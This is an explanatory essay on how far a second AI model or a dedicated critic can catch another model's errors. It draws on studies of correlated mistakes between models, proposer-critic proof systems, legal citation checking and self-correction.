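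A second opinion from a different model is usually more independent, though less so than the different brand name might suggest. In the Fermi study, errors from different models correlated at 0.59, which would make thirty answers worth only 1.65 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so changing the prompt added less independence than changing the family. Kohli found a smaller gap, with correlations of about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies. The three most similar pairs were all between models from different companies. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.60.

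Lower correlation may not reduce shared mistakes by much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims. To compare model families, they used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

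The joint-miss formula shows why the gain was so small. With both error rates at 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the overlap from 9.8% to 8.2%, which removes only one shared error in six even in the ideal case. In the test, the cross-family pairs also included some less accurate models, which reduced the gain. Overlap varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, than between families. A company choosing a second model would probably learn more by testing a few pairs on its own past mistakes than by checking who made the models.

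None of these studies properly tested giving models different information, which may be the most promising option. If nobody uploads a contract amendment, ten models from ten companies will all miss it, but even the weakest could get the answer right if given the amendment. Fortuna and Bertalanič mention looking up reference figures for each question as an untested way to reduce the error that all of a model's answers share. The older research has the same gap. People often suggest that programmers make common mistakes because they work from a common specification, but the Shape of Code article says its author knew of no published study that tests this.

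### Why the correlations don't fit one formula

It is tempting to put every correlation in this literature into the joint-miss formula and compare the results. Most of them don't belong there.

| Study | What the figure measures | Figure | Where it can be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Whether two judges are wrong on the same items | 0.39 | Joint-miss formula and effective number |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Whether two probes accept the same false claims | 0.26 to 0.36 | Joint-miss formula, with each probe's own error rate |
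| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Whether two estimates miss by similar amounts in the same direction | 0.59 to 0.91 | Effective number for averaged estimates |
| Kim and colleagues | How often two wrong answers match | 42% to 60% | Neither |
| Goel and colleagues | Agreement beyond chance, as a share of the maximum | Rises with capability | Neither |
| Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Whether two forecasts miss the outcome by similar amounts | 0.77 | Neither |

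The 60% agreement rate from Kim and colleagues applies only to questions that both models got wrong. If two models are both wrong on 10% of questions, they give the same wrong answer on about 6% and different wrong answers on the other 4%. Comparing their answers would reveal a problem in that 4%.

Spiro found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, had an average correlation of 0.77. This figure needs the most careful interpretation. He asked the models for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. He concluded that the three models act like a single oracle with some noise.

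But the same outcome enters both models' errors, which pushes the correlation up even if the forecasts are unrelated. If two forecasters picked probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the events, with a standard deviation of 0.2, each set of forecasts would have a variance of 0.04. If half the events happened, the outcomes would have a variance of 0.25. The errors would then correlate at 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, which is higher than Spiro's 0.77 for the real models. So a correlation of 0.77 doesn't by itself establish that the models share any mistakes, let alone 77% of them. Better evidence of shared mistakes is that all three models in the same study overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging the three forecasts would leave most of that bias in place.

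Even the right kind of correlation depends on the mix of questions. Suppose two checkers are always right on easy questions and each guesses independently on hard ones, with a 50% chance of being right. If a test has only hard questions, their errors have a correlation of 0. If it has nine easy questions for every hard one, the correlation is 0.47, because both checkers make errors only on the hard questions. Kohli tried to account for difficulty by grouping items based on how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy on his main dataset and the accuracy independent votes would have given, so question difficulty doesn't seem to fully explain the judges' shared errors. Still, two models with a correlation of 0.39 on sentence pairs may not have the same correlation on contracts.

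### What a second model still adds

A second checker can be useful even when the correlation between its misses and the first checker's is well above zero. At a correlation of 0.39, two checkers that each miss 20% of errors would both miss about 10%, half as many as one checker alone. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, disagreement between two probes exposed about two fifths of the better probe's errors.

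It is less clear whether a panel beats its best member. The *SynthAVE* panel did better than every individual judge. Kohli's panel matched the best judge on one dataset and did worse on three others, although finding out which judge is best requires knowing the right answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one model, but the mixed team did no better than the team that used only its best model.

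Those comparisons concern votes and averages. *When Does Verification Pay Off* (2025) instead studied models checking solutions, and found that a checker from a different family is often more helpful than the original model or another from the same family. This advantage grew as the models became stronger, which seems to conflict with the finding that stronger models make more similar mistakes.

A newer pair of models can miss fewer errors than an older pair even if its second model catches a smaller share of what the first misses. Suppose two models each miss 20% of errors, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, and their successors each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.6. The share of errors that both miss falls from 8.8% to 3.1%, so the newer pair is much safer. But the second model now catches only 38% of what the first misses, down from 56%.

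In paddo's log of everyday work, a second company's model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 reviews of code that Claude had already reviewed. Besides the refund and file-access bugs, it found a local control program that any web page could shut down and a deployment check that accepted an empty list of passwords and keys. Claude missed any of these bugs that were already in the code when it did its review.

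The log is much weaker as a measure of how often this happens. Some of the 51 reviews covered the same change, and the 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes. Repeated reviews of one change are correlated, so the effective sample is a good deal smaller than 51. A small model extracted the counts from paddo's review reports, and paddo only spot-checked them. Claude also decided which of the second model's findings were real. If Claude missed a bug because it had learned something false, it may have rejected a correct report of that bug for the same reason, and the log would then understate what the second model found.

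Anyone with a similar setup could run the missing comparison with a second Claude review. They would freeze a set of changes after Claude's first review and send each one to both a fresh copy of Claude and another company's model. A person who doesn't know which reviewer wrote which finding would then decide which findings are real. The result would also help show how many independent votes Anthropic's own Claude reviewers amount to.

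### What agreement and disagreement justify

Agreement between two systems is a reason to be more confident, but how much more depends on how correlated their errors are. If each system gets a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that they are wrong when they agree is 6%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, that chance is 11%. At a correlation of 0.8 it is 18%, so agreement adds very little confidence.

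When all nine judges on Kohli's panel agreed, they were right 91% of the time. When at least one dissented, the majority was right 63% of the time, so disagreement was a good way to decide which items needed a closer look. But the unanimous verdicts were still wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of those errors may be debatable, since the answer key was a majority opinion about what sentences mean. A company could reasonably let nine agreeing models sort its customer emails, but it shouldn't give up a large refund just because they agree.

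Agreement is even weaker evidence after the systems have seen each other's answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of five copies of a model read one another's estimates and revise their own. After two rounds, the spread had fallen by 93%, but the error shared by all of a model's answers was almost unchanged. Someone who saw only the final answers would have mistaken the consensus for strong evidence. It is better to record each system's answer before it sees the others'.

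Two models' answers can sometimes reveal a shared error even when the right answer is unknown. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. It can't detect an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so passing it is weak reassurance.

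Disagreement between two systems is easier to interpret than agreement because, if both understood the question in the same way, at least one must be wrong, however correlated their errors are. When two equally good systems disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is equally likely to be wrong. Taking the more confident answer or asking a third similar model may not solve this problem. Disagreements are most useful for deciding where to gather a different kind of evidence, such as by reading the disputed clause, running the program or phoning the seller.

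When there is no time to resolve a disagreement, it is sensible to do whatever is safest if either answer might be wrong. Knight and Leveson describe how Swedish State Railways did this around Gothenburg, where two separately written programs controlled the signals. If their results differed, the signals turned red.

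## How a proposer and a critic work together

Two conflicting answers show that something is wrong, but not where. A critic reads one answer and tries to find the place. It usually works with a proposer in five steps:

1. The proposer writes a draft.
2. The critic reads the draft and reports possible errors.
3. A judge rules on each reported error.
4. The proposer revises the draft, or the system rejects it.
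5. The loop repeats until a stopping rule ends it.

Suppose a proof relies on the claim that n² + n + 41 is a prime number for every whole number n. The claim holds for every n from 0 to 39, so a proposer that tries only the first few cases will see no problem. The critic reports that n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, and a judge can confirm this with one multiplication. The proposer can narrow the claim and carry on if the rest of the proof uses only values of n below 40, but the proof fails if it needs every n.

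Each step involves a design choice, such as how much the critic sees or who rules on its objections. Developers of systems for mathematical proof have tried several options, and expert mathematicians have checked some of the results.

### What the critic sees

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for open mathematical problems in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro acts as both author and critic. The author maintains a proof, a bibliography and a file of working notes. In each round the critic reads these files and the author's brief comments on the new draft, then writes a report.

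The critic normally keeps its conversation from earlier rounds, which helps it check whether the author has dealt with its objections. But it may become too used to an argument it has read several times, so the system starts a fresh critic every three rounds. If a critic with memory accepts the proof, a fresh critic must accept it too. This last critic sees the working notes but not the author's comments on the draft.

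*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports a test of ProofCouncil and three other systems on ten research problems. The mathematicians who contributed the problems had solved them but had not published the solutions, and at least two experts graded each AI solution. On Problem 10, ProofCouncil's critic with memory accepted the draft in seven rounds, but a fresh critic rejected it each time. The referees also found the proof incomplete.

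The final fresh review was clearly useful here, but memory may not be why the other critic accepted the incomplete proof. Fresh critics gave this final review only to drafts the critic with memory had already accepted. If every review, with or without memory, had a one-in-ten chance of accepting the incomplete proof, seven fresh reviews would all reject it about half the time. The author's comments may also have made the draft more convincing to the critic that saw them.

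*Cross-Context Review* (2026) compares the two kinds of review more directly. Models that reviewed their work twice in the session that produced it did not clearly do better than those that reviewed it once. A review in a new session, with only the finished work, did better than the repeated review. The language of the reviews also differed between these two conditions, so the new session may not account for the whole gain.

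The proposer has more use for its history than the critic does. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Rethlas, an open-source system in which the proposer keeps a continuous history, including its dead ends, so that it can avoid repeating failed attempts. Each new draft goes to a fresh critic that sees only the proof and its references, so it has to follow the argument as written, as a human reader would.

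A fresh critic can still misread the question the same way the author did. Before the First Proof test, Schmitt and colleagues tried ProofCouncil on open problems from other mathematicians, who sent back reviews of 21 outputs. Two of these outputs correctly solved an easier problem than the mathematician meant. ProofCouncil instructs its author to state its interpretation if the question is ambiguous. This helps a person who knows the intended meaning, but probably not a critic that would interpret the question the same way.

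### Objections that a judge can check

If a critic only calls a step doubtful, the judge still has to do most of the work of checking it. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) require critics to supply a witness, which is evidence of an error that a judge can check by reading only a small part of the answer. For example, n = 40 is a witness against the claim about primes. A witness can also be an input that makes a program fail, an algebraic mistake in a particular line, or two statements that contradict each other.

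Marro and colleagues designed their procedure to compare AI models on questions too hard for people to write an answer key. A critic can make three kinds of claim:

- **The answer is wrong.** The critic might give a counterexample.
- **The question is faulty.** The critic might give two reasonable readings that lead to different answers.
- **Nobody can check the answer with reasonable effort.** The critic points to the missing step or undefined term.

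The third kind of claim is useful for omissions. A critic can't give a counterexample to a missing step, but it can show where the step is missing, and the proposer must then supply it.

The critic and the model that wrote the answer may first debate the claim. Other models then vote on it, and a unanimous vote settles it. If the models disagree, a person reads the disputed point and upholds the claim, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. The procedure is practical for very hard questions because the person doesn't have to follow the whole answer.

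An answer is wrong if a judge correctly upholds a witness against it, but if no critic finds a witness, we know only that these particular critics found none. Some errors also have no short witness. A critic of the printer refund can quote clause 11 to show that the deadline runs from installation. But no single passage can confirm a draft's claim that nothing in the contract extends a deadline, so someone has to read all forty pages.

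Requiring exact quotations can lead an author to cite a less suitable source. Rethlas requires its author to quote the full statement of every outside result it cites. In one run, the proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. The author avoided quoting the book and cited a survey instead, but the survey's version of the theorem left out the part the proof needed. Liu counts the proof as correct apart from this citation.

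### Who rules on the objections

ProofCouncil has no separate judge. The author reads the critic's report and decides how to revise, but the system doesn't count the problem as solved until the critic agrees. A critic with a mistaken objection can therefore block a correct proof indefinitely. This seems to have happened on Problem 3, where the critic rejected every version, although the referees found the submitted proof correct apart from minor revisions. Anyone who looked only at proofs the critic accepted would have missed this proof.

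ProofCouncil also made the opposite mistake on Problem 8, where a critic accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim the cited papers didn't support. The referees rejected the proof. Schmitt and colleagues later gave it to GPT-5.5 Pro again. The model partly identified the weak point but underestimated how much it mattered, recommending only minor revisions. It recommended major revisions after seeing the human solution, and fully agreed that the central claim was unproved only after reading the referees' reports.

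In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe OSVerify, a system in which an "error proposer" acts as the critic and a validator rules on each objection in a separate step. By default, the same model fills both roles.

The critic first examines the whole proof. It then splits the proof in two, splits each half again, and examines every piece with the full proof still in view, for up to seven passes in total. For each objection, the critic must quote the text it challenges, explain why that text is wrong and show how the error damages the conclusion. It must also ignore gaps that a competent reader could fill by routine methods.

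The validator receives the problem, the proof and one objection, and classifies the alleged error as substantial, minor or not real. It does this in 16 separate runs. If enough of the runs for any one objection classify the error as substantial, OSVerify rejects the proof.

One confirmed error is enough for rejection, so each extra objection is another chance to reject a correct proof. Say a validator wrongly confirms 2% of baseless objections, independently of one another. If the critic raises ten baseless objections to a correct proof, the system will reject the proof 18% of the time. Careful rulings are therefore worth spending tokens on. In one test, the critic raised 3.4 objections per proof on average, and ruling on them used about as many tokens as finding them.

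Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a vote among 16 reviews of the whole proof. They deliberately used fairly weak models, to imitate proofs that are too hard for the model checking them. The table gives the share of wrong proofs that each method rejected with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, when it could reject at most 5% of correct proofs:

| Test set | Vote of 16 reviews | OSVerify | OSVerify with a specially trained validator |
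|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100, from a university competition | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify, difficult competition-style problems | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval, research problems | 36% | 58% | 62% |

To see what the last row means in practice, suppose 100 of 2,000 attempts at research problems are correct, and both methods keep 95 of those 100. The vote would also leave about 1,220 wrong proofs for people to read, while OSVerify without special training would leave about 800. That would save experts a lot of time, but most of the surviving proofs would still be wrong.

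The extra computation doesn't explain the improvement, because OSVerify did at least as well as voting at every token budget in the comparison. The percentages are probably somewhat optimistic, though, because Nie and colleagues chose the rejection cut-off using the same proofs they reported results on. FirstProof-Eval also has only 35 correct proofs, so the 5% limit allowed just one wrongful rejection.

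They also ran a fairer test on the Putnam problems, using a separate group of correct solutions to set the cut-off. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 wrong solutions and 2 of 50 correct ones. The vote rejected no solutions, because protecting the correct ones required a cut-off that no solution could fail.

With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. OSVerify also found an error in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory open for more than 50 years. Twelve earlier rounds of AI review had missed the error, including some by a newer model than the one OSVerify used. Liu, who reports this, worked on both OSVerify and the proof.

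These cases suggest that a structured search can find errors that ordinary review requests miss. They don't establish OSVerify's precision, which also depends on how many of its objections were baseless. A validator running on the same model as the critic may make the same mistakes.

### Revising and stopping

A critic can write corrections itself or leave them to the proposer. If it rewrites the draft, the new text may need its own review. ProofCouncil avoids this by letting only the author edit the proof. Danus, a larger system that Liu also describes, separates the roles through software permissions. Its workers can submit results but can't declare them true, and its verifier can accept or reject results but can't write to the shared notes.

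Repairs need the same scrutiny as the original draft. Liu describes a mathematician who used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof. OSVerify caught a major error, and GPT-6 Pro repaired it. Three more AI reviews found no problems with the revised version, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof.

ProofCouncil stops when the author, the critic with memory and a fresh critic all accept the proof, or when it reaches a limit on rounds, money or time. Rethlas accepts a proof only when the referee reports no critical errors and no gaps. A strict rule like this makes acceptance stronger evidence that the proof is correct, but it can also keep a system working on a draft that it should abandon. An AI review of ProofCouncil's logs suggested that the author often kept trying to fix one difficulty without getting closer to a full proof. One way to deal with this is to ask the author to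 rethink after three rounds, as the Claude Code team does. Schmitt and colleagues suggest running several author-critic pairs in parallel, which would cost much more.

ProofCouncil solved six of the First Proof problems at about $350 each in model costs. GPT-5.5 Pro, given one request per problem, solved four and cost about $12 per problem. A problem counted as solved if its proof needed at most minor revisions. Both counts leave out Problem 6, where repeated failures at OpenAI's end prevented ProofCouncil from submitting anything.

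In First Proof's third batch, in October, ProofCouncil passed nine of ten problems and GPT-6 Astra passed seven, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). It is hard to tell how much of ProofCouncil's lead comes from criticism, because ProofCouncil also made many more attempts. Its author could also ask a panel of models from three companies for ideas and send calculations to an agent with specialist mathematical software. In the second batch, that agent found counterexamples to several claims in the drafts, so some of the most useful criticism did not come from the critic.

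### When a check fails to run

When a software fault keeps a critic from returning a verdict, the system can let the draft through, reject it or run the check again. Letting the draft through defeats the purpose of the check, and automatic rejection can be almost as bad, as Xu, Zheng and Han found with their own system (*VIVA LA VIDA*, 2026).

The goal was a proof about how much of a two-way conversation an adversary can erase before the message is lost. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed each proposed solution, and all three had to approve it. The software recorded "not approved" whether a model found an error, the review failed, or its output was unreadable.

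Twelve attempts reached the reviewers, but Claude's review failed on ten of them, so those ten could not have passed even with a perfect proof. The runs finished normally, and the people running them saw nothing to distinguish the failures from real rejections.

The fault didn't change any outcomes this time, because GPT returned a real verdict on all twelve attempts and approved none. It would have mattered if one of the ten had been correct. Even much rarer faults are a problem under a unanimity rule. If each of three reviewers independently fails to return a verdict one time in ten, 27% of perfect proofs can't pass.

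Xu and colleagues recommend recording a missing verdict separately from a rejection and alerting the operator. The system could then repeat the failed review. Marro and colleagues have a similar category for disputes that people can't resolve, and they drop those cases instead of counting them for either side.

Having more than one reviewer was still useful. Gemini approved three attempts that claimed to settle the open problem, and GPT rejected all three. With Gemini as the only reviewer, the system would have announced a solution three times. No expert has judged the three proofs, so GPT's rejections may be wrong. A second review by Gemini might also have caught whatever GPT objected to.

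### Criticism stored as fact

The same system had a problem with its memory. After each attempt, another model extracted short results from the proof and the reviews and saved them in a library for later attempts. Of the 93 results added during the runs, 24 came from reviews of proofs that the system had just rejected.

Reviewers often work out what follows from a mistaken assumption. One review stated that p = 1/2 − p/6 gives p = 3/7, and therefore a cost of 3/7. The algebra is right, but the equation may have come from the argument the reviewer was attacking. The library kept the statement without that context, so a later proposer could mistake 3/7 for an established cost. Other saved results were true but useless, such as the fact that a number between 3/5 and 4/5 is greater than 3/5.

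Later proposers did see this material. Of the 1,469 answers they got from the library, 174 cited at least one result taken from a review. Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether this made any proof worse. Results taken from proof attempts were no safer in one respect, since no attempt had passed review.

The simplest remedy is not to save results from reviews, though this would lose any useful mathematics they contain. Xu and colleagues also suggest labelling each result with the argument it came from, and marking it as provisional if the reviewers reject that argument. Danus is stricter, adding a result to its record of established facts only after a verifier accepts it. If the system later withdraws the result, it also removes everything that depends on it.

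### A legal critic that doesn't control the answer

In legal writing, a critic can at least check each claim against its citation. In *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a drafter answers a legal question in a fixed format and cites a retrieved passage for each claim. A critic running on the same model receives the question, the passages and the draft, but not the drafter's reasoning. It labels each claim as supported, partly supported, unsupported or attached to the wrong source.

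The critic has little influence over the answer the user receives. If the draft passes a simple script that checks its format, the system returns it with the critic's labels attached, even when the critic has asked for a rewrite. This happened in 912 of 925 runs. In the other 13, the drafter used up its three rounds without passing the script, and the system returned a visible failure. No run turned a failing draft into a passing one.

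GANDR answered 70.8% of 185 questions correctly with valid citations, against 59.5% for the best alternative. A citation counted as valid if it pointed to a passage the system had actually retrieved, whether or not that passage supported the claim. The lead can't be due to the critic, because removing the critic would leave nearly all the answers unchanged. Part of the lead may come from the drafter's instructions, which left out a self-check that the alternative system had to perform.

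Giving the critic more power made the results worse. In another version, the system accepted a draft only if the critic could verify at least 95% of its claims. Accuracy fell to 48.1%, and 93% of runs never passed. According to Qian and colleagues, the critic wasn't reliable enough for that threshold, so the system rewrote drafts for almost every question, and the drafts got worse with each round.

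The labels may still help a lawyer decide what to check. In one example, the draft said that a marketing agreement didn't address ownership of intellectual property, and cited a clause on revenue sharing. The critic marked the claim as unsupported. No single clause can show that a whole agreement omits something, so the claim could be true, but a lawyer would want to check the agreement before relying on it.

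Two annotators with legal training labelled 148 claims without seeing the critic's labels. On the claims where the annotators agreed, the critic identified those that needed attention with 80% precision and 88% recall. It was much worse at identifying what was wrong with them. Its recall is probably lower in ordinary use. The researchers chose equal numbers of claims with each of the critic's four labels, so it had passed only a quarter of them. If it normally passes a larger share, it will miss a larger share of the claims that need attention.

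GANDR cost about three times as much to run as the best alternative. Since the critic didn't improve the answers, a law firm would need to decide whether the labels save enough of its lawyers' time to justify the cost.

### Microsoft's Critique and Council

Critique, a feature of Microsoft's Researcher tool, gives the critic much more control. One model plans the research, gathers sources and writes a draft. A second model reviews the draft for reliable sources, completeness and evidence for each important claim, then writes an improved report itself. The feature uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others.

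This saves a round of revision, but the reviewer criticizes the draft, rules on its own criticism and rewrites the text in one step. gauravanand describes no later stage in which the first model or a judge can challenge the changes. If a draft correctly counts the printer's refund period from installation, but the reviewer thinks it starts at delivery, the reviewer can put that mistake into the final report.

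Microsoft tested Critique on the 100 research tasks in *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark based on questions people had asked Perplexity's Deep Research product. Critique scored 7.0 points higher than the best system in the original DRACO paper, Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6. Microsoft reports this as a 13.88% improvement, which implies scores of about 50 and 57. With a standard error of 1.9 points, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

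But the comparison is between two whole products, which may differ in their search tools, instructions and drafting models, as well as in whether a second model reviews the work. Researcher might have beaten the Perplexity system even without a reviewer.

Microsoft's separate comparison with single-model Researcher is more informative. Critique improved the scores for breadth and depth of analysis by 3.33 points, for presentation by 3.04 and for factual accuracy by 2.58. Citation quality also improved. The gains were statistically significant in eight of the ten subject areas, but not in academic questions or searches for obscure facts.

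This test still doesn't show whether the second model needed to come from another company, because Critique added another pass over the report and changed the model at the same time. The original model might have produced much of the gain by reviewing its own report in a fresh context with the same instructions. Adding missing topics and reorganising the text, for example, may not require a model with different blind spots.

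Like paddo's log of code reviews, this test lacks a control in which a fresh copy of the first model does the second review. Repeating the test with the models' roles swapped would help show whether the benefit came from using two different models or from one of them being a better reviewer.

The grader adds some uncertainty. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the strictest of the three graders in the DRACO paper, scored the reports against a detailed list of requirements for each task. A strict grader can still miss mistakes it shares with the models it grades, and Critique uses OpenAI models. The written requirements should limit this problem, but human experts would need to check a sample of the reports to find out how much remains.

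In Council, the other option in Researcher, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a complete report without seeing the other's. A judge model then writes a cover letter explaining where the reports agree, where they differ and what each adds. The user can read both original reports, so a mistaken reviewer can't replace a correct statement unnoticed, as could happen in Critique.

Council gives the user more to read and leaves them to settle the disagreements. It also doesn't specifically assign either model to find errors in the other's report, and if both make the same mistake, the cover letter may present it as a point of agreement. Microsoft published no DRACO score for Council, so the test doesn't show which of the two features gives people better answers.

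## When finding an error is easier than giving a right answer

ProofCouncil uses the same model to write proofs and to criticise them. If judging a proof were as hard as writing one, the critic would be wrong about as often as the author, and its verdict would be no more useful than a second opinion. A critic no stronger than the proposer can do better only if checking is in some way easier than producing.

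### How much easier checking is

Anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication. Someone given only 8,051 who looks for its factors by trying the primes in order will make 22 failed divisions before reaching 83. The difference grows with the size of the number. Doubling the number of digits makes long multiplication take about four times as long, but roughly squares the number of trial divisions.

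*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a reliable check can also produce answers, by proposing candidates and testing each one until something passes. Checking is therefore easier than answering because it avoids this search, and a clever method can shorten the search. For example, someone who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7² can factor it immediately as (90 − 7)(90 + 7). No one yet knows whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, which is the P versus NP question.

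A general claim is easy to refute once somebody has a counterexample. According to the Jacobian conjecture, which was open for decades, a set of polynomial formulas that passes a certain test can never give the same output for two different inputs. In July 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced formulas in three variables that pass the test but give the same output for different inputs. According to Liu, others verified the counterexample within a day using proof-checking software. Failing to find a counterexample, though, doesn't prove a claim.

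For some questions, checking an answer requires working through the original problem. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a plan to deal with climate change. Judging the plan may require answers to difficult economic questions, and judging those answers may require predictions about the climate.

Omissions can be hard to catch even in ordinary work. To check whether a report leaves out anything important, a critic has to work out what a complete report would contain, which may take as much effort as writing one. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges could detect omissions and other errors in notes of medical consultations. They removed a fact from some accurate notes and added or altered a fact in others, then had the judges score the notes against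 the transcripts. Eight judge designs scored the flawed note below the accurate one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Rewording the instructions and taking votes didn't solve the problem, but it helped to have the model list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. Looking for a named fact is easy, but making the list is much of the work of writing the note. The more sensitive of two versions of this method still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, along with 6% of the accurate ones. The difficulty of the task may not fully explain this low detection rate, because Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

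In a simpler experiment, Chen, Chen and colleagues (*Judging Is Not Enumerating*, 2026) showed models 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". When models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, those of all sizes were better at judging whether one word fitted the rule than at listing every word that did. The gap almost disappeared when GPT-5.1 could reason first, probably because it could check the words one at a time. A critic looking for omissions in a report has no such list to check.

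### Noticing, locating, confirming and repairing

Suppose a 60-line invoice comes to $180 more than the agreed price. The buyer can notice the error with one subtraction, by comparing the two totals. Locating it could take half an hour, because the buyer has to find the one line that charges for 12 boxes at $90 each when the seller delivered 10. The buyer can then confirm the error in a few seconds by looking at the delivery note, and repair it by changing the line and the total.

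A model can be good at detecting flaws and poor at explaining them. Saunders and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, compared these two abilities using summaries. They trained each model to write summaries, predict whether a summary had a flaw, and describe flaws. Each model then wrote two summaries of the same text, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. One used the model's prediction of which summary was flawed. The other used the model's written criticisms, which people had first rated for validity and seriousness.

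Using the models' written criticisms to choose summaries gave worse results than using their predictions, and the gap was about the same for large models as for small ones. If the criticisms had expressed everything behind the predictions, they should have led to summaries at least as good, so the models could apparently detect more than they could explain. Prediction also did better on a type of logic puzzle, but written criticism did better on addition and reading comprehension.

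A model could show this gap without detecting particular errors that it can't describe. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a writer's style and predict a flaw because that writer's summaries often have one. This would help it choose between summaries, but would give a critic nothing to report. Specific criticisms do help people. When writers deliberately hid a flaw in a summary, readers found it 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with a model's criticisms.

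Newer models still have trouble locating errors. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people marked the first mistake in recorded runs by AI agents on software engineering and computer use tasks. The runs averaged about 30 steps. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, then tried to find the same step. The best result was 27% for software engineering and 32% for computer use. A random guess would be right about 3% of the time, so the models had some skill, but a developer who relied on them would usually start looking in the wrong place. The models were better at telling whether a run had failed at all, though each tended either to flag good runs or to pass bad ones.

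All six models now have stronger successors, which may do better. Rahman and colleagues trained a much smaller model on the human annotations, and it located mistakes better than any of the six, so this ability probably doesn't depend on size alone. The proposer can also make the task easier by numbering its steps. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models failed to give a usable location 27% of the time when they had to quote the faulty text, but less than 1% of the time when they could give a step number.

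Confirming an error is usually easier than finding it, which is one reason OSVerify checks each objection separately. But a model can point to the right place and still be wrong about whether it contains an error. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) describes tests with pairs of medical notes, one with an error and one with that error corrected. Models often reported an error in both. In about 70% of these cases on one dataset, they had pointed to the faulty sentence in the flawed note. They may have picked that sentence because it was of a kind that often contains errors, such as a diagnosis, without being able to tell whether this one did.

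### When models correct their own reasoning

A model that corrects itself has to do all four tasks. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 89%. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. Some earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on this kind of help.

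Telling a model which of its answers are wrong can make it look more skilful than it is. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when researchers did this and let it retry each missed question up to twice. Each question had five options, so guessing at random among the options it hadn't tried would have raised the score to about 88%.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding errors and correcting them separately. They used simple tasks, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and asked models to identify the first wrong step or say there was none. The best model, GPT-4, was right 53% of the time, whereas people without special training nearly always agreed on the answer.

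The researchers then had Google's PaLM 2 redo its own work from the step where the mistake occurred. This fixed between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, while redoing the work from a random step fixed 5% to 22%. Knowing the location helped, but most of the wrong answers stayed wrong. In *MMErroR* (2026), a later study of models that work with images, telling the models which step was wrong helped a little, and telling them what kind of error it was helped more. This suggests that a critic should try to explain an error as well as point to it.

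Even a model that is good at repairing errors can lose accuracy by revising, because it may also change right answers. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)f − as

If 95% of first answers are right and revision fixes 40% of the wrong ones, revision still lowers overall accuracy if it makes more than 2.1% of the right answers wrong. With the same fix rate and a starting accuracy of 50%, revision lowers accuracy only if it makes more than 40% of the right answers wrong.

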